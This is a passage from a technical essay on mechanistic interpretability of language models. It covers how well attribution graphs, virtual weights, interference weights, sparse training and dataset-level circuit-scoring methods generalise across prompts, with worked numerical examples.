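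In an invented example with three prompts, features A and B promote "during" on the first, C on the second, and D on the third. An analyst who groups all four into one supernode can report that the same supernode was active on all three prompts, even though no feature was active on more than one and the four could get their input from different places. Drawing the same two supernodes with an arrow between them on each prompt hides these differences, because the arrow is an average over whichever features are in the supernodes.

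To test such a claim, researchers would have to decide which features belong to the group before looking at the new prompts. They could list the features found on the first six "during" prompts and check whether any are active on the other six. With Haiku's largest dictionary, this list would probably miss a lot, because so many features were active on only one prompt. A rule could work better, such as including every feature whose decoder vector raises the logit for "during" by more than a set amount. Finding these features active on a new prompt still wouldn't be informative, because some feature right before the output has to promote the word anyway. The test is more useful for an intermediate step such as Texas, because Haiku could answer "Austin" with no Texas features active. The rule for that group would have to refer to the texts on which the features activate.

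Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups of features before intervening on each prompt, but a group can still differ between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different features in a category may be active on different prompts. They expect a real solution to need dictionaries with features at several levels of abstraction, so that a general "during" feature can exist alongside its specialised versions. Matryoshka autoencoders are one attempt at this.

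Lindsey and colleagues argue that the amount of generalisation they detect is "only a lower bound", because two different features may belong to the same mechanism without anyone noticing. Splitting a mechanism across features in this way would hide generalisation. But a feature with a different role on each prompt, or a group of features with flexible membership, would make a mechanism look more general than it is, so the true amount could also be lower than they detect.

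### Whether the edges persist

Even if the same features are active on two prompts, the connections between them may differ. An edge combines the source's direct effect through the residual stream with its effects through attention heads. Leaving out normalisation, its weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \Big( V_{st} + \sum_{p} \alpha_p\, U_p \Big).$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight, the fixed connection through the residual stream. The sum runs over all paths $p$ through attention heads. For each path, $U_p$ is a fixed number determined by the weights of the transcoder and the heads, and $\alpha_p$ is the product of the attention weights along the path. Only $a_s$ and $\alpha_p$ change with the prompt.

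In an invented example, a source feature has an activation of 2 on both prompts. It connects to one target through the residual stream, with a virtual weight of 0.5, and to another through a single head, with $U_p$ also 0.5. The head gives the source's position 90% of its attention on the first prompt and 5% on the second.

| Edge | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Through the residual stream | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
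| Through the attention head | 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

If both targets have a threshold of 0.8 and no other inputs, both are active on the first prompt, but only the one connected through the residual stream is active on the second. A reader could not predict this difference from the first prompt's graph, because the two edges look almost the same there.

Normalisation is a smaller problem. In the usual arrangement, it divides everything a feature reads from the stream by the same number, so it can't reverse the sign of a direct connection or change which direct input is largest. But it can change whether the feature activates. If the divisor were twice as large on the second prompt, the edge of 1.0 would shrink to 0.5 and the first target would turn off too.

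Edges through attention are common, because the residual stream runs separately at each token position and any edge between features on different words has to pass through at least one head. In the acronym graph, this includes every edge from a word to its initial, such as the one from "Digital" to the features that promote a D. For the same circuit to handle another invented name, heads at the end of the prompt would again have to attend to the right words, though there might be more of them or they might be in different positions. The graph is computed with the attention pattern from the original prompt held fixed, so it doesn't show whether the heads would do this.

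A matching edge on two prompts may not represent the same connection. Each edge adds up all the paths between two features, so an edge with a weight of 0.9 could run through an induction head on one prompt and a different head on another.

An attribution graph can leave out an important connection. In the circuit for opposites, the features for antonyms seem to help turn "small" into "large" mainly by changing where attention heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of "counterexample" to their method, and they drew the connection as a dotted line because the graph has no edge for it. There is therefore no edge weight to compare between the English, French and Chinese prompts.

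Making the general claim conditional can avoid some of these problems. For example, one could claim that whenever a certain head attends from the end of the prompt to a word, the word's features promote its first letter. This follows from fixed weights and should hold on any prompt, apart from the scaling from normalisation. But it leaves out when the head attends to that word, which may be most of what a reader wanted to know. Methods that account for attention scores by pairs of features could explain this if the same pairs recur across prompts.

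### Which prompts get studied

The last premise concerns the choice of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs on about one in four prompts, and the published cases come from that group. They say this share is hard to quantify precisely and call the cases "undoubtedly a biased sample".

Suppose a team traces many prompts about state capitals, can read a quarter of the graphs, and finds an intermediate state in 80% of those. The team has then confirmed the intermediate state on 20% of all the prompts. The true share could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the unreadable cases have it, to 95%, if all of them do. Tracing more prompts wouldn't narrow this range as long as three quarters of the graphs remained unreadable.

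The unreadable cases probably also differ from the readable ones. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on behaviors where attention wasn't responsible for the interesting part of the computation. Graphs with large error nodes are also harder to use. The sample therefore favors mechanisms that run through features the transcoder has learned. If a model sometimes finds a capital by first identifying the state and sometimes by a process that depends mostly on attention, the first mechanism would appear in a far larger share of readable graphs than of all cases.

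An unsuccessful search is similarly ambiguous. In some poems, Lindsey and colleagues found no features for a planned word. They suggest that Haiku may not always plan, or that their transcoder may lack a feature for the word it planned. Only the first explanation would limit the range of the mechanism, but the graph looks the same in both cases.

Researchers' interests also affect what appears in the graphs. For the Haiku study, the team tagged key nodes and added a pruning step that kept them in the published graphs. This makes a graph easier to explore, but it also means that how often a node appears across these graphs is not a reliable measure of how general it is.

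### How much researchers claim

Ameisen and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, call globally valid circuits the "North Star" of their field and say their work falls short by "only offering a locally valid attribution graph". They consider their approach close in spirit to the circuits that Olah and colleagues found in image classifiers, but say that prompt-specific quantities such as attention patterns limit its generality.

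Lindsey and colleagues put more weight on what local graphs can already do. They compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it leads to, and present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. For some purposes, that is enough. For example, a single well-tested case of planning in a poem refutes the claim that language models never choose a word before they reach it, regardless of how often they plan in other poems.

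They also defend graphs as a source of hypotheses. A trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, although checking it takes longer. Simpler tools can then test the hypothesis on other prompts. On this view, a graph only has to suggest a general claim worth testing, not support it alone. The multi-lab review takes much the same position. Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs as "circuit hypotheses" for other methods to validate and refine, and think that existing tools, though imperfect, are good enough to answer many important questions.

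The same review treats the lack of a global picture as a limitation. It notes that researchers often discover a general algorithm, such as the trigonometric one for addition, by studying many related prompts and finding what they have in common. It suggests merging graphs from several prompts, or training replacement models that preserve the relations between inputs. Goodfire's study of GPT-2 shows why this could help. On the prompt about a war that began in 1711, one feature promotes even numbers after an odd one, which seems useless for choosing a later year. Graphs for many years could show whether this feature belongs to the mechanism or just happened to be active.

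I think the modest position is convincing for discovery, but it doesn't extend to safety audits, where the aim is often to rule something out. An auditor who wants to know that a model has no hidden goal needs a claim about all the situations in which the model might pursue one. Lindsey and colleagues accept this. They say that finding no problem with their present methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

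## Weights between features that hold across prompts

An auditor can't trace every prompt a model might receive, so a claim about all prompts has to rest on quantities that don't change between prompts. A transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors are such quantities. If the connections these vectors define between features were interpretable, researchers could identify a circuit without choosing a prompt, much as they worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves by studying its weights.

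### Three routes from one feature to another

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes by which a source feature can affect a target feature in a later layer. Leaving out normalisation, which rescales all of them, they are:

| Route | What happens | What changes with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-direct | The source writes to the residual stream and the target reads it at the same position | The source's activation |
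| Attention-direct | One or more heads carry what the source wrote, and the target reads it | The source's activation and the attention weights |
| Indirect | The source changes other features, which then affect the target | All of the above, and which of those other features are active |

Only the residual-direct route gives a single fixed number for each pair of features, the virtual weight. A target $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ takes the dot product of its encoder vector with everything that a source $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ wrote to the stream before layer $\ell_t$. Dividing by the source's activation leaves

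$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big)^{T} W_{\text{enc},t}.$$

The sum has one term for a per-layer transcoder and, for a CLT, one term for each of the source's writes that comes before the target. Suppose a source writes (1, 0) at layer 3 and (0.5, 1) at layer 4, and a target at layer 5 has the encoder vector (2, 1). The two writes add up to (1.5, 1), so the virtual weight is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4. A target at layer 4 with the same encoder vector would read the stream before the second write, so its virtual weight would be 2.

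The attention-direct route also depends partly on fixed weights. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply the target's encoder vector by the transpose of a head's OV matrix. The result works like an encoder vector for whatever position the head attends to, so they can list the features that would activate the target most through that head, again without running the model. The list doesn't show when the head attends to those features. Ge and colleagues point out that attention scores also have fixed coefficients, one for each pair of features, but positions still compete for attention. Ameisen and colleagues considered computing virtual weights through every head, but noted that researchers would still need a way to explain where each head attends and that a signal can pass through several heads in a row.

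The strength of the indirect route isn't fixed, even if every virtual weight along it is known. Suppose feature A has a weight of 0.5 to feature B, and B has a weight of 2 to feature C. A's effect on C depends on B's threshold and other inputs, so it can differ from the 1 per unit of activation that multiplying the weights gives. If B has a threshold of 1 and A's activation is 1, B receives 0.5 and stays off, so C gets nothing from B. If another feature also gives B an input of 0.8, B activates at 1.3 and C gets 2.6. Without A, B would have stayed off, so A's effect in this case is 2.6.

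### Fixed connections in GPT-2

Dunefsky and colleagues divide a connection between features into an input-dependent part, the source feature's activation, and an input-invariant part, the virtual weight. They also compute a feature's de-embedding, which lists how strongly each vocabulary token would directly activate it. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

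To see how much they could learn from the weights between features, the researchers tried to work out what some features respond to without reading any of the text that activates them. They could use activations and graphs from a prompt, but could refer to its tokens only by position. One feature's strongest inputs at the current token came from features for semicolons. Its inputs from earlier tokens came from features for years such as 1973, for surnames and for an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is impressive, although they didn't rely on the weights alone, because they had to run the model to find out which features were active.

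Dunefsky and colleagues then studied the task that Goodfire later used for its CLT study, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The graph for one prompt led them to features in MLP 10, which got their input from first-layer features through one attention head in layer 9. They generated all 100 prompts of this form, one for each pair of final digits, and picked the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most across them. The strongest fixed connections to these features through the same head came from features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

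The most variable features respond to years in a certain range and promote later ones. When the researchers kept only the top few and set the rest to zero, GPT-2 did better at the task than when they kept the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raises the logits of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply and ended this advantage. The transcoder never recovered the model's full performance, but a handful of features recovered most of it. The study supports a general circuit claim over a clearly stated but narrow range, a single sentence with 100 different years.

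Ge and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from fixed connections, which they call "edge invariance". If one feature was the main cause of another on one input, they expect it to activate the other again on different inputs, unless something new suppresses it. (The "local" circuits in the title of their paper are those that explain an intermediate feature, and the "global" ones run all the way to the output. The words don't refer to one prompt and many.)

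The clearest example is a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. On the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for opening brackets supplies 104% of the first feature's activation at the 1s, 103% at the 2 and 314% at the 3. The shares can exceed 100% because other inputs are negative, especially those from a feature for closing brackets. On average, 84% of the opening bracket's contribution comes through a single attention head. Because the connection uses attention, its virtual weight alone doesn't guarantee the same effect in every text. But the head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, so the connection is fairly stable across texts, though it weakens with distance from the bracket.

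A second example shows why similar prompts need separate checks. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and does the same if the first two names swap places. Earlier studies had treated the two orders as one task. Ge and colleagues confirmed those studies' main conclusions but found subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders.

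### Large weights that do nothing

These studies examined a few features at a time, starting from features active on a chosen input. Interpreting all of a CLT's virtual weights is much harder. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

The likely reason is interference, meaning that some virtual weights between features are nonzero but have no effect when the model processes the inputs it receives. Interference follows from superposition, because the vectors of millions of features can't all be perpendicular in the residual stream. Almost every pair of features therefore has some virtual weight, whether or not that weight is useful.

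An invented example with three features in two dimensions shows how such weights can be harmless. The features are vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, and the model needs to read each one back separately. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others, but the dot products are 1 and −0.5. When only one feature is active, the other two receive −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the unwanted weights have no effect. When two are active together, each receives 0.5 instead of 1. This error does little harm if the two are rarely active together.

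To find out how common interference is, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their pruned graphs of addition, with an equal number from each layer. They computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, then checked which pairs were ever active together on about 150 million tokens. Most of the smallest weights connected features that were never active together but, more surprisingly, so did a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, even among the top one in a million. The size of a virtual weight is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model uses it.

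The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which some pairs are active together. It is less informative about negative weights, because a negative weight may keep two features from ever being active together.

Better evidence requires a model in which researchers know which connections should exist. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them:

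$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T} h + b).$$

The virtual weights from input to output features are the entries of $W^{T}W$. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. Interference can be defined either as the difference between the network's actual weights and these ideal ones, or as the weights that can be removed without increasing the loss. When a second network was trained from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

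In this simple network, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. This would work less well in real models. In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, the useful and useless weights of a feature for base64 text overlapped in size. The researchers reproduced the overlap by training a network to approximate a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. They describe the whole note as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

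Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on text. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to a possible next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A badly trained transcoder can't be the cause, because the source and target are both tokens.

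However, large weights aren't always misleading. In the same model, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters, as expected, and removing these weights would make the predictions worse.

Olah and colleagues think interference can probably be ignored in alignment research, since it doesn't benefit the model, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference weights are still real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An unusual prompt could activate two features that are never active together in ordinary text, and the weight between them would then have an effect.

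### Filtering weights by activity

One way to remove interference is to combine each virtual weight with statistics about when the two features are active. Ameisen and colleagues define the expected residual attribution (ERA) from source $i$ to target $j$ as

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. ERA is the average strength of the residual-direct edge across all the attribution graphs one could compute for those tokens, counting the edge as zero when the target is inactive. Dunefsky and colleagues had computed the same quantity.

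Weak activations often have less to do with a feature's main meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

In an invented dataset of four tokens, the target's activations are (1, 0, 3, 0). The table compares three possible sources, one of them once with a positive weight and once with a negative one.

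| Source | Activations | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | (2, 0, 4, 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| $k$ | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k$, negative weight | (0, 5, 0, 0) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| $m$ | (100, 100, 100, 100) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For source $i$, the average of $a_j a_i$ is (2 + 12)/4 = 3.5 and the average of $a_j$ is 1, so TWERA is 3.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. Source $k$ has a virtual weight ten times as large but is never active together with the target, so its TWERA is zero. Zero is the intended result if the virtual weight is interference.

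The third row shows how TWERA can miss inhibition. On the second token, source $k$ now lowers the target's input by 5 × 2 = 10, which may be the only reason the target is off. TWERA is still zero, so a researcher who filtered by it would discard this connection. Circuits like the one that stops Haiku from declining questions about famous people depend on such inhibitory connections.

Source $m$ has the opposite problem. It is always strongly active, so it ranks first despite its tiny virtual weight. But it adds the same amount to the target's input on every token, so it can't explain why the target is active on some tokens and not others. Ameisen and colleagues similarly found in their data that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. They conclude that TWERA changes which connections look important, in addition to removing interference.

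In practice, TWERA still helps: many more of the "say a game name" feature's connections make sense when sorted by it. It keeps the relevant ones that were already near the top, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee, and drops many unrelated ones. In Haiku, global weights showed that features for harmful requests get input from features for specific kinds of harm. But Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand. Both measures also leave out attention, and their values depend on the text used to compute them. A pair of features with a TWERA of zero on web pages could have a large one on prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

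A more accurate filter may not be enough. Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of the virtual weights in their one-layer transformer. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much removing it would increase the loss. They report that effectiveness gives results quite similar to ERA-style measures. Writing out the virtual weights between all tokens, positions, features and outputs expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to 331 million. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

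That leaves about 50 million weights for a model with a single layer. Many seem to matter. In a random sample, 48% helped the predictions on average, though many only slightly. The researchers estimate that about 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still over twice the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that no way of ranking the weights would do much better, and that progress requires different units.

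### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The most successful use of virtual weights so far is on addition. Ameisen and colleagues started with a graph for one prompt, "calc: 36+59=". (They added "calc:" because their 18-layer model does much better with it. Haiku doesn't need it.)

Researchers can test every case of adding two numbers from 0 to 99, which they can't do for most behaviours. For each feature active on the equals sign, they plotted its activation for all 10,000 pairs. The plot shows everything the feature responds to on these prompts. Diagonal stripes mean that the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid of dots means that it depends on the last digits of both numbers.

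The graph has several parallel paths. One works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate the 6 + 9 lookup-table feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with different precision, and one of them leads to features for sums of about 92. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together produce the right answer. Almost no features represent the full solution until the last layers.

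The lookup-table features are there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature that reads directly from the two numbers has an input of the form $h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c$, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

Suppose a feature should respond only when the sum is 5, and each addend contributes separately to the feature's input. The feature has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so its input must be above its threshold in both cases. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same total as the inputs for those two cases, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold, and the feature would wrongly respond to it. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup-table features provide. The same argument applies to the model's own neurons.

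Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of one supernode at a time in Haiku. Suppressing the features for 36 ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path, including the lookup-table feature and the features for sums ending in 5. The features for a sum of about 92 remained mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the numbers weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path.

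The answer 98 looks as if Haiku added 9 to itself for the last digit, since 9 + 9 = 18. If so, suppressing the features for 59 ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The stronger evidence is that the first digit stayed the same while the last one changed.

### From one sum to 10,000

To go beyond 36 + 59, the researchers kept every feature that is active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections made sense given the plots. Features for the individual numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 get input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The researchers could therefore find a more general version of the 36 + 59 graph in the weights,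 without combining graphs from separate prompts.

The restriction to addition probably explains much of this success. An interactive version for the 18-layer model includes 2,931 features, which form fewer than nine million pairs, compared with about 100 trillion for a CLT with 10 million features. Most of the possible interference disappears because it involves features outside the set. The complete plots also let the researchers judge whether a connection makes sense without guessing a feature's meaning from examples. The step from lookup-table features to sum features happens at the equals sign, so it can use the residual-direct route, which virtual weights describe.

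The first step is different because information about 36 and 59 has to reach the equals sign through attention, which virtual weights leave out. The step may work the same way for all 10,000 prompts, since the numbers are always in the same places, but the weights don't show this, or whether the step would work in a sentence such as "I had 36 apples and bought 59 more".

Ameisen and colleagues note that global weights describe the algorithms of the CLT-based replacement model, "though not necessarily the underlying model", which here is Haiku. The features' activations on the 10,000 sums come from Haiku's own residual stream, so there is good evidence that the same features recur. But the virtual weights between them belong to the CLT, and for this study the researchers report interventions only on 36 + 59. Repeating these interventions on a random sample of sums would show how often Haiku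 uses the CLT's connections.

The CLT might also be splitting up a single procedure, such as the trigonometric one that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. They identified a few directions that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these directions preserved much of a model's performance on addition. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT features largely show the same method, split into high- and low-precision versions. Some features don't fit, such as those for numbers that start with 95. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their less important features could be artefacts of the periodic way the model represents numbers.

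### Training for readable weights

Researchers can also train a model whose weights are mostly zero, instead of filtering the weights of a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained such models and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with a similar loss. When they removed a circuit's few nodes and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task fell severely, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

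The remaining weights also seem easier to understand one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests this on a sparse model of computer code, a sparse and a dense model of simple stories, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its interpretability tests, far more than in the dense models. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining one weight is only a first step towards explaining a behaviour.

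These models, like the sparse-attention models of Draye and colleagues, are not the ones already in use. Gao and colleagues address this by training a sparse model together with an existing dense one. Linear maps called "bridges" translate between the two at each layer, and training favors accurate text prediction even when a computation switches between the models. This ties the sparse model more closely to the dense one, but accurate predictions when computations switch between models don't prove that both models take the same steps.

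Sparsity also has drawbacks. Turner and colleagues summarise the work as trading capability for interpretability, though the trade-off is less severe in larger models. They also report that Drori repeated the sparse training and found circuits that were small and easy to read but could be unfaithful to what the model computes. A method that searches only for the smallest circuit with a good loss can therefore have the same problem as a CLT that reaches the right output by a shortcut. Another approach applies sparsity to the CLT itself, masking most of the virtual weights during training so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This targets interference directly but doesn't by itself guarantee that the remaining connections are those of the original model.

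Parameter decomposition splits an existing model's weights into components that add up to the original weights. In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, training favors simple components, with only a few needed for any input. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses simpler components and estimates how much each one matters by removing components at random. According to Turner and colleagues, this version is more robust and easier to scale, and follow-up work has extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2. Because the components add up to the model's own weights, the method has no separate network that could learn a different computation, but it may still divide the weights incorrectly.

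Olah and colleagues doubt that such a sum is always the right description. They imagine a network that has to double two features. If the features are never needed at the same time, the network can store them in one dimension, the first as positive values and the second as negative ones, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. A sum can't give each feature its own component for doubling, because the two weights of 2 would add up to 4. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but this seems less natural in higher dimensions, where features may share their weights only in part.

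Parameter decomposition doesn't remove interference either. Turner and colleagues point out that components in different layers still communicate through the residual stream, so multiplying them produces virtual weights with much the same kinds of interference. They suggest looking for a better set of units, in which most weights are useless or harmful and the few useful ones can be interpreted. In their one-layer model, for instance, grouping tokens by language or part of speech might help.

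## Testing a mechanism on many prompts

A model's fixed weights show which connections it could use, but researchers have to run it on many prompts to find out which ones it uses and how often. Some researchers define a circuit over a whole dataset by measuring how much each connection matters for a task on average. The resulting circuit covers many inputs but may not describe any one of them well. Others build a separate graph for each prompt and look for what recurs. These graphs describe each prompt in detail, but someone then has to decide when two of them show the same mechanism.

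### Scoring connections over a dataset

Dataset-level circuits usually consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, not transcoder features. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between these components. To score the edges, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. In activation patching, they run the model on the clean prompt but give one edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt, then measure how much the answer changes.

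This takes a separate forward pass for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{T}\, \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ measures how sensitive the loss on the clean prompt $s$ is to the input of $v$. A lower loss means better performance on the task.

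The weakness of EAP is that it looks at the gradient only on the clean prompt, where the loss may happen to be flat. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this by averaging the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts. They call the method EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, and use

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{T}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big),$$

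where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the two prompts. Five blends are enough in practice.

In an invented example, an edge carries 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The loss falls by 1 as the edge's value rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Corrupting the edge therefore raises the loss by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the edge's EAP score is 0. If the edge's value rises evenly over five blends, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.2 and the score is −3 × −0.2 = 0.6. With more blends, the score approaches the true value of 1.

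Hanna and colleagues then select a set of high-scoring edges and test whether these are enough for the task. They run the model on the clean prompts but replace every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value. If the model's performance is $b$ on clean prompts, $b'$ on corrupted ones and $c$ with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{c - b'}{b - b'}.$$

For instance, if the right answer leads by 4 logits on clean prompts, 0 on corrupted ones and 3.4 with only the circuit intact, the score is 0.85. This score is the sufficiency standard, and the researchers aimed for 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

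On six simple tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was largest for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But when GPT-2 was tested on whether John gave the bag to Mary, both methods' circuits levelled off at around 0.6 on the usual measure, while circuits chosen by actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

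The same measure can test whether two tasks share a mechanism, by running the circuit for one task on the other. One task was to name the country for a capital ("Tirana, the capital of") and another was to name a category ("diamonds, and other"). The two circuits shared 58% of the components that appeared in either. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Two versions of the task with years had a similar overlap, 64%, and each circuit worked well on the other's task. A moderate overlap is therefore weak evidence of whether two tasks share a mechanism, and the same caution applies to counting the features that two attribution graphs have in common.

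### What the average hides

A faithfulness score of 0.85 could mean that a circuit preserves 85% of the behaviour on every prompt, or that it preserves all of the behaviour on 85% of prompts and none on the rest. Only the scores for individual prompts can show whether the mechanism is general or covers just most of the dataset.

The score also depends on what replaces the edges outside the circuit, as the comparison of edited circuits showed. Hanna and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts and expected average values to give similar results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices of this kind. One reason is that each choice changes what the circuit has to compute. If the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", the edges outside the circuit still carry the information that a verb comes next, so the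 circuit only has to supply whether the verb is singular or plural. If the replacement values are all zero, the circuit has to supply all the information needed for the prediction.

Also in 2024, Shi and colleagues turned the usual requirements for a circuit into formal statistical tests of whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits built into a model by hand did well, but circuits discovered in trained transformers met the requirements to varying degrees.

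Another problem is that most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions. An edge that scores +5 at one word and −5 at another totals zero and drops out of the circuit. An edge that scores 1 at each of eight positions ranks above one that scores 6 at the only position where it matters. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. Preventing scores from cancelling changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings made in the same way from different parts of the data differed by only 3.9%. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

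The position-aware method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores connections between positions, separately for a head's queries, keys and values, so it can detect effects on where the head attends, which an attribution graph cannot. On prompts about the years of a war, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

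Prompts of different lengths need a further step, because the fifth token of one sentence may play a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, the subject span is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and might be "Black Plague" in another prompt. They then add up the scores within each span and compare spans across prompts. A language model can assign the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. However, every prompt must have the same spans in the same order, so the circuit describes only sentences with that structure.

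An average can also get its sign from a handful of examples, which bootstrapping can detect. Researchers draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original one, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute each edge's average score, repeat this many times, and keep only the edges whose average nearly always has the same sign. In this invented case, two edges have the same average:

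| Edge | Scores on four examples | Average | Resampled datasets with a negative average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Q | 5, −1, −1, −1 | 0.5 | 32% |

Edge Q's average turns negative whenever the new dataset leaves out the first example, which happens with probability (3/4)⁴, or 32%. Bootstrapping would keep P and discard Q.

Bootstrapping doesn't guarantee that an edge does the same thing on every prompt. If an edge scores +1 on 70 prompts and −1 on the other 30, its average is positive in practically every resampled dataset, so bootstrapping would keep it even though it works against the answer on those 30 prompts.

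### Planning the next word but one

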